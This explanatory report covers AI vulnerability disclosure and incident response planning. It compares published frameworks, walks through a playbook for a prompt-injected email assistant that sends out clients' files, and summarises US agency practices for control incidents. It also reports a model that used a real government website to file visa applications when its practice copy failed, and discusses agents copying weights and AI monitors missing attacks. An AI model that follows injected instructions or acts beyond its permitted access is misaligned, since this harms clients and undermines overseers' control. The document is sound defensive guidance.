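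An invented example shows how much the length of the disclosure period matters. Suppose 20 other people are searching a program, and each has a 1% chance per week of finding a particular bug. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 18% after one week (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 93% after 13 weeks (1 − 0.99²⁶⁰). The real figure may be higher, because a bug that one AI tool has found is probably easy for similar tools to find.

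Supporters of secrecy can answer that most of those 20 people may be defenders, and that finding a bug is only part of building a working attack. Publication reveals the bug to everyone at once, including criminals who would not have found it. Access to the best tools is also uneven. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have at times restricted their strongest models for finding vulnerabilities. Users also need time to install a patch after a volunteer has written it.

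The available figures show that maintainers are overloaded, but they don't measure how often two people find the same real bug. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during a three-week period in March, and that most were false or low-quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had suspended their paid bounty in January. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, also stopped taking new reports.

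*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google followed in October, when it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says that the pause is temporary and that Google had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings. Invented bugs are a reason to filter reports better, but they do not affect how long a real bug should stay secret. The 263% rise in CVE submissions that NIST reported does not settle that question either, because each CVE identifier is meant to stand for a different flaw.

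To show how often flaws are rediscovered, a bounty platform could calculate and publish the share of valid reports that repeat a flaw still awaiting repair. If that share is 2% after 90 days, the usual disclosure period is safe enough for most flaws, but if it is 40%, maintainers should assume that attackers also know about the flaws they haven't yet repaired.

Companies that use AI to search other people's software can reduce the load on maintainers in the meantime. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* principles call for human review of each report, a suggested fix where possible, and a pace that suits the maintainers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws that AI agents find. Slower reporting leaves more time for somebody else to find a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue, so the most dangerous flaws should be reported first.

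Maintainers could publish a short notice telling users how to protect themselves within days of confirming a serious flaw, and keep the technical details private until users can install a fix. The fix for MONAI Label was public in its source code for over a month before users could install it. A notice in October telling them to block outside access would have revealed little that the code did not, and would have protected anyone who acted on it. A weakness in a model may never be corrected, so the details need a set publication date, and the manufacturer should have to give reasons each time it asks to change that date.

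## What an AI incident response plan contains

A manufacturer sometimes receives a vulnerability report after an attack has begun. Its staff then need an incident response plan, and deployers need their own.

### The parts of a plan

A plan for ordinary cyberattacks already has most of the right parts. The table shows what AI adds to each.

| Part | What it settles | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems and events the plan covers | Harmful behaviour with no attacker behind it |
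| Inventory | What the organisation runs and who owns it | Model version, system prompt, connected tools, data within reach |
| Roles | Who decides, investigates and speaks for the organisation | Who may switch an AI system off, and who may switch it on again |
| Severity levels | How quickly to act and whom to wake | Whether other copies of the model may do the same thing |
| Contact list | Whom to call at any hour | The AI developer behind the product |
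| Logging rules | Which records to keep and for how long | Prompts, retrieved documents, memory, tool calls |
| Playbooks | Steps for one kind of incident | Prompt injection, poisoned data, an agent that exceeds its limits |
| Notification steps | Which authorities and customers to tell, and when | Duties under AI law as well as security and privacy law |
| Exercises | How staff practise | Doing the work without the AI system |
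| Review | What changes afterwards | Repeating the attack against every new model version |

A plan that starts only when a security alarm goes off will miss many AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That share may be quite different today, because most of those incidents came before language models were in wide use. It may also be skewed because reporters hear about biased decisions more readily than quiet thefts. The finding is still a good reason to include malfunctions in the plan's scope. A slow loss of accuracy doesn't need an overnight response, so the plan can pass it to the team that maintains the model.

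The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, suggests a division of roles in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). An incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an engineer carries it out, lawyers advise on it, and the communications team is informed. Because lawyers may take an hour to answer at 3 a.m., the plan should let the person on duty suspend the system first and consult afterwards, within limits that management has agreed in advance. An accountancy firm with no AI engineer can give this power to anyone who knows how to revoke the email assistant's access to the mailbox.

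Brennen recommends that every AI system have a "short-term containment plan" before anyone starts using it. Staff may need weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and the plan covers what they should do with it in the meantime. For the email assistant, one page would be enough. The instructions could be to turn off sending and web links, send replies by hand, and suspend the assistant completely if files are still leaving the firm.

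Staff should be able to judge the severity level from what they can see in the first few minutes. CoSAI suggests considering how serious the incident is, how far the harm reaches, which regulators may take an interest and how it affects customers. At the accountancy firm, a hostile email that the assistant ignored could go into a weekly summary. If the assistant drafted a message to a stranger and an employee caught it, the IT specialist would look into this near miss the same day. The loss of one client's file would bring in a senior partner. If files were still leaving the firm, staff could suspend the assistant without asking anyone.

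The firm should keep its contact list outside the mailbox, and responders should coordinate by telephone rather than email, because the firm may have to cut off the mailbox or an attacker may be reading it. The firm has no contract with the AI developer, so the last contact on its list is the software company. The software company's list should include someone at the AI developer who answers at night.

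### Records to keep as evidence

Responders need records from the time of the incident because they cannot count on recreating what a language model did. An engineer can usually reproduce an ordinary bug by running the program again with the same input, but a language model may give a different answer the second time.

| Record | What responders learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full text the model received, including the system prompt | Whether an instruction came from the employee, the manufacturer or a stranger |
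| Documents that the search tool retrieved | Where the hostile text was, and which other files the model read |
| The model's version and settings | Whether an update may have caused the problem, and what to test |
| The assistant's memory | Whether a hostile instruction could take effect again later |
| Tool calls and their results | Which files the assistant opened and where it sent them |
| Approvals | Whether an employee agreed to the action, and what the employee saw |

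Memory here means notes that the assistant stores in one session and reads in later ones. If the assistant has saved an instruction from a hostile email in those notes, deleting the email does not remove the instruction.

Tool calls are better evidence than the assistant's own explanation because ordinary software records them as they happen. If an employee asks the assistant why it sent the file, the answer is more text from the same model and may be wrong. Anthropic had a related problem when it reviewed its own tests and relied too much on what its models had written about their beliefs.

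These logs are also a security risk, since they contain clients' letters and perhaps passwords. The plan should specify who may read them and when to delete them. Brennen also wants plans to cover the chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence, so that a court or insurer can trust the evidence later. Responders should avoid pasting a hostile email into another AI assistant for a summary, because that assistant may also follow the hidden instruction.

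### Playbooks, exercises and reviews

A playbook is the part of the plan that deals with one kind of incident. CoSAI gives each playbook six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, how to contain it, how to repair the damage and what to tell people. Its sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, tampering with an agent's memory, false documents planted where a model will retrieve them, and stolen cloud credentials. CoSAI also describes CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks that lets software carry out some steps. Automation suits measures that are quick and easy to reverse, such as withdrawing a tool. A person should normally decide whether to suspend a system that customers depend on.

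In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. In one of In-Q-Tel's 60-minute exercises about AI failures, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. Staff can learn from such a discussion that two managers each expected the other to make the decision. They should also practise on the real system, because they won't discover by talking that the button for withdrawing mailbox access no longer works.

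CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident afterward to find its causes rather than someone to blame, and giving each improvement an owner and a deadline. It also suggests using material from the incident to train the model and update the monitoring tools. This could help the model resist a similar attack, but the material may include files that the attacker stole. The manufacturer should replace those files with invented ones before training.

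### How the published frameworks differ

Several organisations have published frameworks for building an AI incident response plan. In-Q-Tel published a guidebook in 2024. The OWASP Foundation, which produces free security guidance, released its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* in July 2025. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, proposes a framework called the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS).

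| Framework | Purpose | Main audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, version 1.0 | Add what is specific to AI to existing response procedures | Security leaders, engineers, responders, compliance staff | Roles, phases, sample playbooks, case studies |
| OWASP's guide | Respond to incidents in generative AI applications | Security teams | Guidance limited to generative AI |
| In-Q-Tel's guidebook | Connect ordinary incident response with AI failures | Practitioners, including in the US government | Policy topics, containment plans |
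| AI-IRS | Explain which abilities an organisation needs | Executives, response teams, policymakers, small firms | A way to assess AI systems, with future scenarios |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Set cybersecurity priorities for AI | Cybersecurity and AI professionals | Desired outcomes, from governance to recovery |

CoSAI's framework is the closest to something a response team could use during an attack, but it classifies incidents in two different ways. Its summary sorts them into four groups, including bias and misuse, while a later chapter uses five groups based on the part of the system involved. A team should choose one classification before it designs its forms.

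The AI Safety Institute assesses a system by its observability (how well staff can see what it is doing and why) and its controllability (how precisely they can limit it). If the accountancy firm can switch the email assistant off but has no logs, it cannot tell whether the fault is in the search tool or the sending tool, so it has to shut down everything. If it has good logs but cannot withdraw a single tool, it can see the problem but not confine it. It is useful to check for both abilities before buying a product. The institute's claim that AI "autonomously updates and evolves during operation" is too broad, because the weights of most commercial models stay fixed between releases. But the documents, memory and tools around a model change from day to day, so the institute's advice still applies.

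The Cyber AI Profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only about a fifth of its tables, by page count, concern response and recovery. NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. An organisation that already uses the Cybersecurity Framework could use the draft to look for gaps but would still have to write its own playbooks.

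A small firm doesn't need all five. It could use In-Q-Tel's topics as a checklist and adapt CoSAI's prompt injection playbook. In-Q-Tel's topics include when to watch an attacker and when to intervene, which many plans leave out. Watching can reveal how far the attacker has got, but it makes little sense while an assistant is emailing out clients' files.

### The ten practices of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for control incidents, mainly those at organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover an incident in five stages.

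| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents; 2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit or stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before agents run again |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

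To prepare for incidents, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, telling it clearly what is out of bounds, and limiting its network access to a list of approved addresses where possible. Developers should block unintended communication between agents, look for ways an agent could copy its own weights, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security settings. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, which shows why an approved list matters. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. A network filter that allowed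 only the practice site would have blocked the applications.

The agencies also advise developers to set severity criteria for control incidents and near misses, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and work with independent auditors. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations for this work, including METR and Redwood Research. Critics ask why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. A serious case may need both, because the firms know more about intrusions and the research organisations know more about why a model misbehaves.

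**Detect.** METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies monitor their models in test environments almost entirely with other AI systems, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. An AI monitor can miss an attack or have the same weakness as the model it monitors. A developer can reduce this risk by adding fixed rules that no model can bypass through persuasion, such as an alarm for any connection to an unapproved address, and by having people check a random sample of the activity the monitor has cleared.

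**Respond.** Collecting evidence can conflict with the agencies' recommendation of single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the developer discards after each test so that an agent cannot hide anything there for later. Discarding a machine also destroys its records, so the developer has to copy the logs elsewhere during the test. To shut down quickly, the developer must already have a policy specifying which events should stop a test, and software that can enforce it.

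**Recover.** According to CyberScoop, the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. OpenAI made some repairs after its agents caused an outage, but the intrusion at Hugging Face followed only days later, which shows the danger of restarting too early.

The practices on notifying the government appeared as the White House was asking for more. Hoefer reports that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The task force's statement is not law, and the ten practices remain voluntary, so a developer's plan should record legal requirements separately from officials' requests.

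NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices, but in the document itself the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. An accountancy firm, for example, can restrict an agent's access and run drills, but it has no model weights to guard or test environments to isolate.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them, but this advice is for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. They offer no separate list of practices for a company attacked by another organisation's agent. Such a company would need to know how to recognise the attack, which records to request from the developer, and how to confirm that the developer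 has deleted any stolen data. It may also have to act alone, as Hugging Face did at first.

### A playbook for the email assistant

Suppose the accountancy firm has allowed its email assistant to send routine replies without approval. At 10:20 one morning, a mail server rule flags three outgoing messages to an address that nobody at the firm has written to before. Each has a client's accounts attached. The employee named as the sender knows nothing about them. An email that arrived at 10:05 contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant followed it.

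| Time | The accountancy firm (deployer) | The software company (manufacturer) |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Turns off sending and web links; blocks the address; saves the logs and the hostile email; calls the software company | Confirms the call; stops its logs from deleting themselves; looks for the same pattern at other customers; blocks similar emails |
| First day | Lists every file that left; removes the hostile email from the mailbox, search index and memory; replaces exposed passwords; tells affected clients; starts its legal notifications | Reconstructs the assistant's steps; decides whether to withdraw the sending tool for everyone; warns customers; contacts the AI developer; starts its legal notifications |
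| First month | Answers clients' questions; tests the repaired assistant; decides which features to restore; reviews its own response | Builds and tests better protection; gives customers a written account; files its final reports; adds the attack to its regular tests |

The firm should turn off the assistant's sending tool before it knows the cause. At 10:20 it cannot tell a prompt injection from a stolen password or a fault in the assistant. If messages keep going out after that, an intruder probably has an employee's password, and the firm should switch to its playbook for stolen accounts.

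The firm and the software company each have evidence that the other needs. The firm needs the complete record of the assistant's sessions that morning, the model version, and a list of every file the assistant opened. Even a file the assistant didn't attach may have leaked if the assistant quoted it in a message. The software company needs to know which tools and accounts the firm had connected, and it needs the original hostile email, because a forwarded copy may lose the hidden text. The firm can usually supply all this without handing over its clients' accounts, and should black out anything the investigation doesn't require.

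The software company may hesitate to share a full record because it includes the system prompt. It could withhold the confidential parts of the prompt and still provide every tool call, which the firm needs to work out the damage. The software company needs the AI developer to tell it whether the model changed recently and whether the same attack has affected other products. The developer needs the exact text the model received, since it can't investigate from a summary.

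Deadlines fall throughout the first day, so the firm has to notify people before it knows everything. In an honest early message, it might tell a client which of her files were taken and when, and that it is still investigating the cause. It should not tell her that the attacker has deleted the files, because it cannot check.

### When to switch the assistant back on

The firm and the software company may never learn exactly why the model followed that instruction and ignored others. They can still restore the assistant if they show that the same thing would now do little harm. Before the firm turns sending back on, it should have evidence of the following:

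- The hostile text is gone from the mailbox, search index and memory, and the firm has replaced any exposed passwords.
- Ordinary code blocks the harmful action whatever the model writes.
- The original attack and many reworded versions now rarely or never succeed.
- A staged attempt sets off the alarm, and the logs record every step.
- A named person has approved the restart and can reverse it within minutes.

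The protection in ordinary code matters most. An engineer can test it without involving the model, by calling the sending tool directly with an unapproved address and checking that it blocks the message. This test is repeatable, like a test of an ordinary patch.

Tests of the model give weaker assurance. Suppose the software company makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for attacks like those it tried. But an attacker can send many emails, each with a small chance of success, and will try wordings that the testers didn't think of. A clean test result therefore supports restoring drafting, but isn't enough to justify restoring sending without approval.

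The firm can restore features in stages. Summaries and searches might return after a day or two, with sending and web links still off. Drafts that employees must approve could follow once the software company has finished its tests. Automatic sending should come last, perhaps only to addresses already in the client list and never with attachments. Some risk would remain, because an attacker may have taken over a client's real account. The firm might reasonably decide that automatic sending saves too little time to be worth restoring.

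The incident closes when the firm has sent its last required report, each improvement has an owner and a deadline, and someone has checked that the most important ones are in place.

### Does AI need a plan of its own?

Hall and Burt, of the law firm bnh.ai, think AI incident response plans can often build on existing ones. They see AI as software with familiar bugs and attacks, which organisations should document, test and monitor like any other valuable software. The US government's AI Action Plan similarly calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, as Raunak and Cihon explain. The AI Safety Institute also presents its framework as an extension of ordinary incident response.

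Hall and Burt do not think an ordinary plan is enough by itself, because AI systems are unusually complex, become less accurate as the world changes, and are certain to be wrong some of the time. An attack may show up only as heavy use of a model, without the usual signs of a break-in. They therefore combine ordinary incident response with model risk management, a practice from banking in which people who did not build a model test it, question it and monitor its use. Even that combination leaves gaps, so their free sample plan adds steps for newer AI risks. Their firm writes such plans for clients, which gives it an interest in saying that organisations need one.

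There is a good case for a separate AI plan because many AI incidents have no attacker to remove. Fixing a biased recruitment system, for example, requires expertise in statistics and discrimination law more than in network security. Restoring an uncompromised backup also does not help if it has the same weakness. CoSAI calls a specialised framework "a necessity" for reasons like these.

Having two plans is a problem because staff must choose between them before they know what has happened. The AI Safety Institute says that many AI incidents first look like ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and only later analysis suggests that AI was involved. In the example above, the firm could not tell at 10:20 which kind of incident it had. Two teams might each wait for the other to act, or one might wipe a machine that the other needed as evidence.

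Most deployers would do better with a single plan that has one emergency number, one person in charge, a containment page for each AI system and a playbook for each likely kind of AI incident. This is a larger change than adding "AI" to a list of covered systems, but it keeps the first hour of a response simple. Developers of highly capable agents need more, because the danger may come from an agent inside their own test environment that can react to the response. NIST seems to be taking a similar approach. After its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, it listed two future tasks: updating its general response guidelines and exploring separate resources for model developers.

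### What is known about whether plans work

Some of the evidence comes from two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents that CISA ran in 2024 with companies and other organisations. The first lasted four hours and simulated an attack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The second, described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, tested a draft playbook for sharing information. Participants included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. Testing a draft on the people who will use it is a sensible way to find confusing instructions. But participants in an exercise know that an incident is coming and have set aside time for it, so they may respond much better than they would to a real incident.

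OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case suggests that having a procedure is not enough, since the managers who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. A plan could require the incident commander to search recent near misses before closing an incident.

A company knows its own systems best, but such reviews depend heavily on what it chooses to examine. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations into recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, as limited and voluntary. The investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.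 GovAI sees this as a gap in the rules.

Some evidence also suggests that many organisations have no plan. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese companies had set up emergency procedures for security incidents of any kind. The survey doesn't show how much a plan would have helped.

None of these sources compares similar organisations with and without a plan. A simple comparison would mislead, because organisations with plans tend to be larger and to have more systems to attack. They probably also detect a larger share of attacks, so they could report more incidents even if their plans worked well.

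Researchers could run a fairer test at modest cost. They could recruit firms that use similar email assistants, give a randomly chosen half a playbook, and stage the same harmless attack on every firm at a time that only one manager at each knows. They could then measure how many minutes passed before the assistant stopped sending emails, how many fake client files it sent, and whether the logs were complete enough to list those files.
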